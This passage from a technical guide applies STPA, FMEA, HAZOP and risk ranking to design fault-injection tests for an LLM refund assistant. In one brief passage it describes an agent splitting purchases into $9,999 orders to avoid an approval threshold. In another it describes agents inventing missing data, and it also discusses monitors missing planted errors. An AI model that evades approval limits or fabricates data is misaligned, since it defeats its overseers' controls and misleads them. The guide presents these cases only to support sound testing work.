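| Feedback and other information | The planner reads an old record that shows a refunded order as unpaid | Order-lookup reply | Out-of-date content |
| Control path | The planner sends one call, but a queue delivers it twice | Refund call | Duplicate message |
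| Controlled process | The refund tool accepts the call but never pays | Payment instruction | Missing message |

For the feedback class, the context table helps identify the faults. If the planner follows the rules, it will give a hazardous refund only when it mistakes the context for the safe one in the top row. Comparing the hazardous row with the top row shows what it would have to get wrong. For example, if the order is eligible and has its approval but the shop has already refunded it, the planner only has to treat it as not yet refunded. Three of the seven hazardous contexts require one such mistake, three require two, and one requires three.

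A single injected fault is therefore most likely to cause the unsafe control action in the three contexts that need only one mistake. But one fault can sometimes cause several mistakes. For example, if the lookup tool returns another customer's order, an ineligible order that the shop has already refunded could look eligible and not yet refunded.

The team also needs to know which message could cause each mistake. Thomas breaks each variable into the things that determine it. In his example of a proton-beam machine for treating tumours, the area about to receive radiation depends on the beam and the patient's position, which in turn depends on the table and how the patient lies on it. Likewise, eligibility for a refund depends on the purchase date in the order-lookup reply and the refund window in the policy text, so a tester can corrupt either one.

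Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "order record out of date", instead of whole scenarios. Such a list makes it easy to overlook how factors combine, and they warn that it essentially reduces STPA to FMEA.

### Turning a row into an injection

The loss scenario determines the injection point and the fault type, the context of the unsafe control action determines the trigger, and the hazard determines the test oracle. The loss scenario also determines how long the injection should last, if the team has recorded whether the problem is temporary or persistent.

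In one row, the order is eligible, the shop has already refunded it, and any required approval is present. The unsafe control action is the planner issuing the refund call again. In one loss scenario, a customer returns a $60 pair of shoes. The planner calls the refund tool, which pays the customer, but the confirmation is lost on the way back. The planner assumes the call failed and repeats it.

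| Part of the injection | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Injection point | Refund reply | Loss scenario |
| Fault type | The message goes missing | Loss scenario |
| Duration | One reply | Loss scenario |
| Trigger | The payment record shows a refund for an eligible order that has any approval it needs | Context |
| Oracle | The payment record shows two refunds for the same shoes | Hazard (H1) |

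The trigger has to use the payment record, because the context in an unsafe control action is the true state. If the refund tool rejects the first call and the tester drops its reply, the planner receives nothing, as before, but the shop still owes the money and a second call is correct. The run would end without a hazard, and the team would learn nothing about double refunds.

If the injection works as planned, the run can end in several ways. The planner might look up the order before trying again, see the refund and stop. It might repeat the call, and the refund tool might reject the duplicate. Or the shop might pay twice. Only the double payment counts as a hazard, but the team should also log the rejected call, because the planner still gave an unsafe command and only the refund tool's duplicate check prevented a double payment.

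The same row can produce other injections. For example, a fault can duplicate the planner's correct refund call on its way to the refund tool. The oracle is the same, but a double payment would point to a missing duplicate check, which no change to the planner's prompt would fix.

A context may also not occur during a run, as happened in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), a driving study that used STPA contexts as triggers. With the refund assistant, a tester can often avoid this by preparing an order in the right state.

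### When no component has failed

The table also has a row for the two-item order that leads to two $150 refunds. Both items are eligible and have not yet been refunded, but the second refund takes the total above $200 without the required approval.

Here the translation rule gives only part of an injection. The context provides the setup, a two-item order worth more than $200. The hazard provides the oracle, which checks whether the shop has paid more than $200 on the order without a review. The rule gives no injection point or fault type because every message is correct.

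That doesn't hold for every scenario without a failure. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft that landed on a very wet runway. Its wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up, so the software did not register the landing and kept the pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

In a related example about automatic brakes, they list reasons a controller might not receive a touchdown signal in time. A sensor or switch may have failed, but the wheels may also be sliding on water, a filter may be delaying the speed reading, or a crosswind may be producing contradictory readings. A tester can imitate the effect of any of these by withholding the touchdown signal. So a scenario without a failure can still suggest a fault to inject if it makes a message missing, late or misleading.

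The split refund has no such message, but a tester can replace a single $300 call with two $150 calls. This forces the split in every run, even when the planner would not have split the refund itself, and shows whether anything downstream adds up the payments. If the shop later fixes the problem by keeping a running total for each order, the tester can also inject a fault by corrupting that total.

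ISO 21448, a standard for car makers, covers hazards of this kind, in which a function is unsafe even though nothing has malfunctioned. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) adds a step to STPA in which the analyst includes the circumstances that trigger the hazard in the loss scenario. A product team could do this by adding a column to its list of tests. Where the fault type is blank, the team would use this column to record what to vary instead, such as the number of items in the order.

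### The RAVEN II study

The 2015 study by Alemzadeh and colleagues is an early model for deriving fault injections from STPA. It examined RAVEN II, an open-source surgical robot that a surgeon operates from a console. The robot's control software sends commands to the motors, while a separate safety processor controls the brakes. The two exchange messages over USB and are supposed to always be in the same state.

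Using STPA, the team identified an unsafe control action in which a motor command was given while the software and the safety processor were in different states. One possible cause was faulty USB communication. STPA did not specify how to inject such faults, so the team studied the robot's source code to find the functions where they could arise, the key variables in those functions and each variable's normal range. They used this information to set each injection's location, target variable and trigger.

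For the USB fault, the location was the function that reads incoming packets, and the target was the variable for the safety processor's state, which the fault held at zero. The software interpreted the zero as an emergency stop in the hardware. It then went into emergency stop itself and stopped sending the safety processor the regular signal that confirms normal operation, which caused the hardware to actually stop.

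The 2,146 runs covered 45 scenarios, with faults at 25 locations in 13 functions. Most of the faults had no effect, or none that the logger fully captured. Of the 23 scenarios that corrupted the console inputs or the control algorithm, six led to unintended movement, a collision or broken cables. A safety check caught nine, four left the robot hanging harmlessly and three had no effect. (These add up to 22, and the paper does not explain the missing scenario.) Another 17 scenarios involved communication between the software and the hardware, and they accounted for most of the hazards that the robot's safety mechanisms missed.

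The results support taking the trigger from the context, because the same fault could be harmless in one state and dangerous in another. When the team repeatedly set the estimated motor speed to zero while the robot was moving into its starting position, an instrument hit the floor of the surgical field. The same fault had no effect after that phase. Out-of-range console inputs did nothing during start-up, but could make the instruments jump once the pedal was down. However, the team ran the speed fault only five times, and ran one fault in the motor commands only once because it broke cables on both arms.

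The study also shows that the translation rule doesn't specify which wrong value to inject for an "incorrect process model." In the refund assistant, a wrong value matters when it moves the order into a different row of the context table. With a 30-day refund window, changing an order's age from 45 days to 25 is a fault worth injecting because it makes the order look eligible. Changing it to 40 leaves the order ineligible, so the planner's decision shouldn't change.

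The injections also revealed that the safety processor received no feedback from the motors or brakes, even though the robot's original specification required it to monitor them. The study shows that unsafe control actions can be translated into faults, and that injecting those faults can find real weaknesses. It did not include a random fault-injection campaign for comparison, so it does not show that STPA chose better targets than random selection would have.

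### STPA and agents' tool calls

An agent's tool calls are commands, so the four kinds of unsafe control action apply to them directly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* considers all four for each controller in a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model. One hazard it identifies is the tool emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved. Under the translation rule, the unresolved errors would be the trigger, and the oracle would check whether the email was sent.

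Doshi and colleagues use STPA to write rules for tool calls. In their example, a user books a private medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment by telling the user's coworkers why, even though every tool works correctly.

From this they derive two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details unless the user agrees to more, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees about any change. They restate both as rules that software can enforce. No email may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient, and one email to every attendee must directly follow each calendar update. In STPA's terms, the privacy rule forbids giving a command in a certain context, and the notification rule forbids withholding one. But their procedure goes from losses to harmful behaviours to requirements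 without a context table, so nothing prompts the team to look for contexts it hasn't thought of.

They check these requirements with a model rather than by fault injection. They describe the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic, and have a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. The search quickly finds leaks of private data without the rules and no violations with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and block the modelled leaks, but they did not test a running agent. Their future plans include software to intercept real tool calls.

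The guarantee also depends on each tool correctly labeling its data as private or public, because a rule can't stop the agent from revealing a private appointment that is labeled public. The label is therefore an obvious place to inject a fault. A tester could change the appointment's label to "public" just before the agent writes to a colleague, then check whether the email reveals the appointment. To test the notification rule, the tester could drop the email tool's confirmation after a calendar update and count how many emails each attendee receives.

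Another limitation, according to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), is that rules derived from STPA cover only the hazards someone listed at design time. The paper proposes checking each action against a policy and the live state of the system before the action takes effect. This check would detect that an order had already been refunded if its data on the order were current, so a tester would want to corrupt that data too.

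## Listing the failure modes of components and interfaces with FMEA

FMEA starts from a product's parts instead of its losses. For the refund assistant, it identifies some faults already found with STPA, such as the lost refund confirmation. It also identifies failures that are easy to miss when thinking about a single refund call, such as a checker that no longer rejects anything.

### The columns of the worksheet

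FMEA worksheets look similar across industries because standards specify the table and the steps for filling it in. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) names the international standard IEC 60812 and a handbook from the American and German car industries. A worksheet for the refund assistant needs seven columns: item, function, failure mode, local effect, system effect, cause and existing control.

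The item is the component or interface under examination, such as the order-lookup tool. Its function is what the rest of the product relies on it to do, here to return the current record of an order. A failure mode is one way the item can fail to perform that function, so a vaguely stated function leads to vague failure modes.

One way to fill the failure-mode column is to ask how much of the function is missing. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which preceded PHASE, sorted failure modes into loss, partial performance, excess and unintended behaviour. It applied these categories to a filter that should remove sensitive records from training data. The filter might remove nothing, miss some sensitive records, or remove harmless records as well.

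The effects take up two columns because a failure that looks minor where it happens can have serious effects further along in the system. *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes the aviation guideline ARP 4761, which defines FMEA as finding the effects of each failure mode "on the next higher level". A team repeats that step until it has traced the effects to the whole product. For the refund assistant, the system effect should be one of the hazards H1 to H4, because the oracle checks for those.

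The cause is the underlying fault, and the existing control is whatever should prevent or reveal the failure. In most worksheets, the team also rates severity, occurrence and detection so that it can rank the rows.

### Four rows for the refund assistant

| Item | Function | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Cause | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Return the policy in force | Returns last year's policy | The planner works with a 60-day limit instead of 30 | The shop refunds a 45-day-old order (H1) | Nobody deleted the old page | The checker reads the draft |
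| Refund tool | Pay the refund and confirm it | Pays, but the confirmation is lost | The planner treats the refund as unpaid | The shop pays twice (H1) | The connection drops after payment | The tool rejects duplicate calls |
| Checker | Reject drafts that break the policy | Approves everything | Bad drafts pass | The shop pays refunds it should refuse (H1) | Somebody changed the checker's prompt | The approver, for large refunds only |
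| Order-lookup tool | Return the current order record | Times out | The planner has no order record | The refund is late (H3), or the planner guesses and pays wrongly (H1) | The database is overloaded | The planner tries again |

Each row of the FMEA table gives the tester an injection point and a fault type. The tester can imitate the failure mode without reproducing its cause, for example by holding back the lookup reply instead of overloading the database.

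| Failure mode | Injection point | Fault type | When the fault matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy text | Retrieved policy text | Out-of-date content | The order is older than 30 days but no older than 60 |
| Confirmation lost | Refund reply | Missing message | The refund has gone through |
| Checker approves everything | Checker verdict | Altered content: a reject becomes a pass | The planner has drafted a bad refund |
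| Order lookup times out | Order-lookup reply | Missing message | The planner needs the record to decide |

Most of the last column isn't on the worksheet. Only the lost confirmation has its trigger there, because the description of that failure mode includes the fact that the refund has gone through. The row for outdated policy text doesn't give the age of the order. If a tester swaps in the old policy while a customer is asking about a ten-day-old order, both versions allow the refund and the tester learns nothing about H1.

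STPA can supply the context that the FMEA row lacks. In its context table for the refund call, giving the refund is hazardous when the order is ineligible. The tester can combine that context with the FMEA row and give the planner the old policy only when the order is 45 days old.

The worksheet's cause column helps in deciding how long an injected fault should last. An old page stays in the document store until somebody deletes it, so the fault should affect every retrieval in the conversation. A dropped connection may affect only one reply.

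The control column lists the safeguard to test. For the outdated policy, that safeguard is "The checker reads the draft," which may be weaker than it looks because the checker receives only the planner's draft and reasons. If the reasons cite a 60-day limit, the checker can catch the mistake only if its own instructions contain the correct limit, so the team needs to test whether the checker catches it.

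### Why models are hard to fit into the worksheet

The order-lookup tool has a clear function, and its failures are easy to recognize. The planner's entry in the function column might be "decide refund requests correctly", but the team can't work out from that which faults to inject.

An FMEA worksheet can keep the same form for a learned component as for ordinary software, but the failure mode "incorrect output for some input" is far too broad to guide a tester. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that the unusual faults of a learned component, such as a badly chosen training set, all lead to this failure mode. Ordinary software also fails in this way, so the paper concludes that the existing rules for failure analysis apply to machine learning.

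It helps to split the function into several smaller requirements. The planner should propose refunds only within the refund window, for the amount the customer paid, to the account that paid it, and with approval when the total for the order exceeds $200. Violating each requirement is a separate failure mode, which the tester can inject by replacing the planner's output with a specific bad call.

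The team also has to decide whether a refusal to answer is a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That is sensible for a single difficult refund, but a planner that hands over every request could leave customers waiting past the promised date (H3).

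Another difficulty is that models make mistakes even when nothing has broken. If the lookup tool returns the wrong order, somebody will look for a defect, but a planner that misjudges one request in fifteen may be working as well as it ever has. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), an FMEA for a medical machine-learning workflow, rates failures as "inevitable" once they occur more than 5% of the time, which would put this planner at the top of its scale.

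The mistakes are also hard to predict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls language models' abilities "spiky", meaning that a model can do well on a hard task and fail on an easier one that seems related. Small changes in wording or chance can also alter the result. In the paper's invented example, a forecasting agent analyses complex market data correctly but reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units".

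A team could see some planner errors without injecting faults, just by running the product normally, but this is slow. If the planner proposes the wrong amount once in a hundred conversations, the team needs about a hundred runs to see one case. Replacing the planner's output with a wrong amount produces the error in every run.

The third difficulty is that models often make the same mistakes. Suppose the planner drafts 40 bad refunds in every 1,000 conversations. If the checker's errors are independent of the planner's and it misses one bad draft in ten, the shop will pay about four bad refunds. If the checker misreads the policy exactly as the planner did, it will miss all 40, and the shop will pay them all. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components.

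Even if the checker's model comes from another supplier, it may still miss the planner's mistakes. Reid and colleagues point out that different models often share training data, basic design and training methods. Anything the planner and checker share therefore needs its own row on the worksheet. To test the effect of a shared element, the team can give both models the same ambiguous policy sentence and count how often the checker passes the planner's mistake.

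### Guide words

A team that fills the failure-mode column from imagination will mostly list failures it has already seen. Engineers in the chemical industry faced the same problem, and one of their solutions was HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis). A HAZOP team divides the system into functional parts and combines an attribute of each part with a short list of guide words. Each combination suggests a deviation from the design, and the team asks what could cause it and whether it would be dangerous.

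Applied to the refund call, common guide words give the following deviations.

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The planner never sends the call |
| More | The call refunds $130 instead of $30 |
| Less | The call refunds $30 instead of $130 |
| As well as | The call also refunds an item the customer is keeping |
| Part of | The call refunds part of what is due, and another call follows |
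| Other than | The money goes to a different account |
| Early | The call goes out before the approver has answered |
| Late | The call goes out after the promised date |

Five of these eight deviations are kinds of altered content, which was a single fault type in the earlier count. The guide words divide that type into faults that a tester can write.

"Part of" is the most interesting entry because it describes the $300 refund that the planner splits into two $150 payments. An FMEA team could therefore find this case even though no component breaks. But someone would still have to trace the effect to the $200 limit and notice that neither payment reaches it.

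Before DeepSTPA, Qi worked on HILLS, a version of HAZOP for systems that contain machine learning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HILLS at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses cameras and an object detector to find a dock.

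The usual guide words work well at the system level. For example, "no" applied to the data flow from the camera to the classifier means that no images arrive, which could make the vehicle drift off course. A separate acoustic guidance system could be a safeguard. To inject this fault, a tester could cut off the images and then check whether the acoustic system keeps the vehicle on course.

For model development, HILLS changes the meaning of some guide words. "More" and "less" refer to the amount of data instead of the volume of a substance, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. It also adds five words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" covers data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable" covers data that nobody can label.

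Combining "wrong" with labelling gives wrong labels, which reduce the model's accuracy. This failure mode is plausible, but testing it requires retraining the model, a drawback it shares with DeepSTPA's development faults. For the refund assistant, the new words are more useful when applied to messages between components. For example, "invalid" covers a value that conflicts with another part of the product, such as a delivery date in an order record that is earlier than the purchase date.

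HILLS is also meant to connect causes across levels by matching guide words, so that "no localisation" in the model might be linked with "no action" in the system. Qi and colleagues concede that choosing guide words is subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause, which makes the matching fail. Guide words are good for prompting ideas, but two teams using them can still produce different worksheets.

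### Lists of observed and expected failures

Records of real faults in other systems can supplement the possible failures that guide words suggest. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 resolved issues and code changes from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. They analysed a sample of 385 by hand and sorted the faults into 34 types.

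Many of the faults were at the boundary between a model and ordinary software. Mismatched data formats were the root cause in 28.0% of cases, and changes in the software packages a project depended on accounted for another 21.9%. The study also found that wrong time values typically came from faulty date conversions. A refund team might overlook this kind of fault. If a purchase date shifts one day earlier, an order on the last day of its refund window becomes ineligible.

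Of the 145 practitioners surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met, though some wanted more on coordination between agents and on errors of meaning. The sample leans towards infrastructure, with 234 of the 385 faults coming from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. It probably includes too few silent failures, since somebody had to notice and fix each fault for it to be counted. The percentages are a reason to include format faults on the worksheet, but they don't show how often such faults will occur at a particular company.

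Other lists are based on failed runs instead of repaired code. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups agent failures into reasoning, control flow and action. One category is insufficient context, where the model makes a bad decision because essential information is missing from its input. Any message to the planner can arrive incomplete, so these messages are a clear injection point.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a list by Cemri and colleagues, who drew 14 failure modes from more than 1,600 annotated runs of multi-agent systems. The modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. The same summary describes "over-helpfulness", in which an agent fills in missing information instead of reporting that it is missing. This applies to the row where the order lookup times out, so the team should check whether the planner invents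 a purchase date, as well as whether it retries.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list 12 example failures and rate the severity of each. In one, which closely resembles H4, an assistant recalls a previous user's health data in a new session. They describe the ratings as their own illustrative judgements, not validated scores, so a team can borrow the failure modes but should rate their severity for its own product.

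Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in Australia, focus on groups of agents whose setup and deployment one organisation controls. They identify six failure modes. A tester could provoke five of them by injecting a fault and the sixth with a choice of targets.

| Failure mode | What happens | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error passes through the others unchecked | Change one figure in the first agent's output |
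| Communication failure | An agent misunderstands a message | Replace a precise term with an ambiguous one |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models make the same mistake | Give them all the same misleading input |
| Conformity bias | Agents accept and reinforce one agent's false claim | Insert a confident false claim early in the discussion |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what the others know or will do | Remove a message about another agent's plans |
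| Mixed motives | Agents meet their own targets at the organisation's expense | Give two agents conflicting targets |

Their invented example of mixed motives is similar to the split refund. One agent's goal is to keep plenty of stock, and another's is to keep cash in the bank. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Every message is correct, so a tester has to give the agents conflicting goals instead of corrupting a message.

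The list covers what could happen and how to study its likelihood, but the organisation has to assess severity. The team therefore still has to fill in the system-effect column.

### AI-FMEA and earlier adaptations

Pan and colleagues published the most recent adaptation, AI-FMEA, in September 2026. It divides failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and the wider network and its governance. Its summary table lists 12 failure modes with their typical causes, detection signals, and controls.

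The levels are useful because the same incident can look different at each one. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed. The outdated refund policy is a similar case. The retriever may have matched the customer's question correctly, and the planner may have applied the text correctly, but the product as a whole used the wrong rules.

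The column of signals also helps testers decide what to log. For tool failures, the table lists a rise in tool errors and longer sequences of actions. If the order lookup times out and neither signal appears, the failure may be silent.

AI-FMEA is incomplete as a worksheet for choosing tests. Its table has no scores and no columns for function, local effect or system effect. A refund team would have to add its own hazards before it could write a test oracle. The paper recommends concentrating tests where failures are likely to be frequent or severe, and its suggested tests include injecting crashes, omissions and wrong values into agents. But its three case studies concern self-driving cars, a classifier and errors in perception, so they don't show how well the table works on an agent that calls tools.

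In an earlier adaptation, Carter and colleagues apply FMEA to training data for aircraft systems before anyone collects it. They ask what would happen to the model if a particular feature, source or set of samples were wrong or missing. For failure modes, they refer to CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,469 entries for computer vision. The analysis mainly helps a team decide what data to collect, although some CV-HAZOP entries could also be injected as faults into a running vision system.

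*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* applies FMEA to each step of a clinical workflow and reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to three: hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. This keeps the worksheet short, but in the refund assistant "improper input" would cover the old policy, the missing order record and the notes about another customer, each of which needs a different test.

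*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from FMEA while the product is running. Monitors detect problems, and software sorts them by severity so that people look only at the serious ones. In a trial on a synthetic auditing task, the software sent 243 findings to human investigators and 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. A refund team could also add failures found in monitoring to its FMEA worksheet.

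### FMEA and STPA on the same product

In a 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image product. They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They then looked at three parts of the product's life: preparing the training data, combining the image model with prompt and image filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished tool for storyboards.

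The lead author carried out the analyses, with comments from three co-authors. Like STPA, FMEA took 10 to 12 hours for each part, so the six analyses took roughly 60 to 72 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews.

| Part of the product's life | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
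| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and don't show that the methods are equally good. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different things, and most of the lists were deliberately incomplete. The FMEA for the filmmaker, for example, covered only three of the seven steps in the creative process.

Both methods identified filters that remove too much or too little. They also showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including words from marginalised groups, so that the model would never learn them.

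STPA identified additional problems in communication between people. The team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late, or a client might give the filmmaker instructions too late. STPA also showed that feedback from the image filter to the product team was missing, which the later PHASE study reported as well.

The paper is less specific about what only FMEA found. It says FMEA thoroughly examines each step in a process, and the sample worksheets do cover individual functions in detail. One failure mode they list is a prompt filter that works for English but misses Arabic written in Latin letters. Another is slow image generation.

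Part of the difference comes from what the analysts chose to examine. The FMEA of the training data listed filtering steps, while the STPA diagram included teams and the instructions they give each other. If the FMEA had listed "send the filtering requirements to the product team" as a step, "sent too late" would have been an obvious failure mode. An FMEA can also include people, though they are easier to leave out than in an STPA diagram.

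FMEA's entries were easier to turn into fault-injection tests than STPA's. A tester can quickly make a prompt filter miss Arabic written in Latin letters. But preventing late requirements from another team requires changing how the company works, and no fault injected into the software would imitate them well.

The same person used both methods on the same material, so ideas from one analysis could have influenced the other. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and there were no later failures to check the lists against. The study shows that both methods can be used unchanged on a generative product, but controlled comparisons are needed to determine which finds more.

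### One failure at a time

Critics of FMEA object that it considers failures one at a time. ARP 4761, as quoted by Carter and colleagues, describes FMEA as typically used for the effects of single failures. An outdated policy and a checker that approves everything can each seem tolerable in separate rows of an FMEA table, but together they lead to a bad refund.

The objection is stronger for products built on models than for most machinery. Ignoring double failures is reasonable when each failure is rare and independent of the others, but models are wrong fairly often and their errors tend to coincide.

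FMEA can answer much of this with the control column. Each control is something a second fault could disable, so the worksheet already indicates which pairs to test. The four rows give four pairs:

- The planner receives the old policy, and a reject from the checker becomes a pass.
- The refund confirmation disappears, and the tester switches off the refund tool's duplicate check.
- A reject becomes a pass on a large refund, and the approver receives a case summary that hides the problem.
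- The order lookup times out, and the planner's second attempt times out too.

That is far fewer than the 36,315 possible pairs counted earlier, and there is a reason to test each selected pair. Even a worksheet with 50 rows and one control per row gives only 50 pairs, or 1,000 runs at 20 runs each.

FMEA can also catch a single fault that spreads. In the forecasting example from Reid and colleagues, one misread number leads to excess materials, overtime and a fleet of unnecessary trucks. An FMEA team can follow that chain if it keeps asking what each effect leads to. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* notes that FMEA is meant for broad coverage more than for long causal chains, so in practice the team may stop too soon.

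The control column still misses some combinations of faults. Suppose an approval request arrives late, the planner sends another, and the approver agrees to both. The refund tool now has a spare approval, so if a fault duplicates the refund call, both payments appear to have permission. Neither the late request nor the duplicate call disables a control listed for the other, so an analyst wouldn't see from the worksheet that they should be tested together. An analyst using STPA is more likely to find this pair, because the method involves checking whether an approval can remain valid for too long.

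Even when a team tests one failure at a time, the effect will show only if the rest of the product works well enough. Boston and colleagues planted errors in bundles of audit documents and ran them through an early-stage system whose components were not yet properly connected. Across 220 runs, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because the system's existing defects hid the errors. This was one synthetic test of one unfinished system, but the same thing could happen to a refund team. If the planner often fails to receive order records anyway, an injected timeout will make little visible difference. The team should first run the assistant without injected faults and fix any broken connections.

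## Ranking the candidate faults and dividing the test budget

The refund team now has to rank the failure modes in its worksheet and the unsafe control actions on its list. FMEA ranks failure modes by risk priority number, which engineers use to decide what to fix first. Choosing which faults to inject first requires a different ranking, and the team also needs a rule for how many times to repeat each test.

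### The risk priority number

A team rates each row of the worksheet from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity (*S*) is how bad the effect would be, occurrence (*O*) is how often the cause arises, and detection (*D*) is how hard it is to catch the failure before it does harm. The detection scale runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, so a 10 means that the failure will probably slip through. The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings:

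RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

The result is between 1 and 1,000, and the team works down from the highest. Here are the results for the refund assistant's four worksheet rows, using invented ratings.

| Failure mode | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy text | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |
| Refund confirmation lost | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Checker approves everything | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| Order lookup times out | 4 | 8 | 2 | 64 |

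The permissive checker gets a 9 for severity because every bad draft would pass, a 2 for occurrence because somebody would first have to break its prompt, and a 9 for detection because a wrong approval looks like a right one. Timeouts are common, but they do less harm and raise an error.

### Problems with the number

The ratings are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings treats it as if it were. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiation treatment, points out that claims such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity for this reason. Averaging several people's ratings has no formal validity either.

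Very different failures can also get the same number. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) reports that some values come from 24 different combinations of ratings, while 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can't occur. In an example from *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), a life-threatening failure with excellent detection (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2) and a barely noticeable one with little or no detection (2, 6, 10) both score 120.

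A mild, frequent failure can outrank a severe, rare one. Suppose the planner often misspells customers' names, and the team rates this 3 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 6 for detection. The product is 162, the same as for the checker that approves every bad refund. If someone raises the occurrence rating to 10, the misspellings rank higher.

Small disagreements between raters can also change the ranking. If one engineer gives the checker a 3 for occurrence instead of a 2, its RPN rises from 162 to 243 and it overtakes the lost confirmation.

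Ciani and colleagues compared several replacement formulas. Adding the ratings removes the gaps, but up to 75 combinations then share one total, and the outdated policy and the permissive checker would tie at 20. Exponential formulas separate the combinations better, but their results are hard to interpret. Every formula they compared either left a problem unsolved or added a new one. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, rank the team's qualitative ratings without turning them into numbers.

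### Action Priority

Car makers have largely adopted a table instead. In 2019 the industry's American and German associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that recommends Action Priority (AP) in place of the RPN. The team looks up the severity, then the occurrence, then the detection rating in the table to find a priority of High, Medium or Low. For a High, it has to improve the controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough. For a Medium, it should do one or the other, and for a Low, it may take no action. SAE International also adopted the method in *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard.

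The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection, according to *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022). The table rates the outdated policy and the permissive checker High, and the lost confirmation and the timeout Medium, so the checker now ranks above the lost confirmation despite having a lower RPN.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of ratings to see how often the two methods disagree. Of the 3,199 sets that came out High, 249 had an RPN below 100, the cut-off he used for the comparison. Another 625 sets had an RPN of 100 or more but came out Low. He spread the ratings evenly over the scales, so these figures reflect the scoring rules, not real companies' worksheets.

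Panyukov and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of risks, because it ranks the need for action. A High rating means the team should change a control or justify keeping it as it is. The rating doesn't measure how much the team would learn about the product by injecting that fault.

### Ranking for injection

An injection forces the fault to occur. Last year's policy may reach the planner once a day or once a year, but in the test it arrives in every run whose trigger occurs, and the tester sees how the rest of the product responds. The occurrence rating doesn't affect that response, so the team can set it aside and use severity and detection to choose what to inject.

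| Failure mode | Action Priority | *S* × *O* | *S* × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker approves everything | High | 18 | 81 |
| Outdated policy text | High | 35 | 56 |
| Refund confirmation lost | Medium | 24 | 56 |
| Order lookup times out | Medium | 32 | 8 |

Multiplying severity by detection gives high scores to faults that would do a lot of harm without anyone noticing. Barsalou describes organisations that take a common shortcut, multiplying severity by occurrence instead and ignoring detection. That score ranks the permissive checker last, behind the timeout.

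Severity times detection is also a product of ordinal ratings, so the objection to the RPN applies to it. This matters little here. The checker has the highest rating on both scales and the timeout has the lowest on both, so any sensible way of combining the ratings would put them first and last. Only the tie in the middle depends on the arithmetic. The lost confirmation is more severe and the outdated policy is harder to detect, and their equal scores of 56 don't mean they are equally dangerous. With a longer list, a team could sort the entries into a few broad groups and ignore small differences in score.

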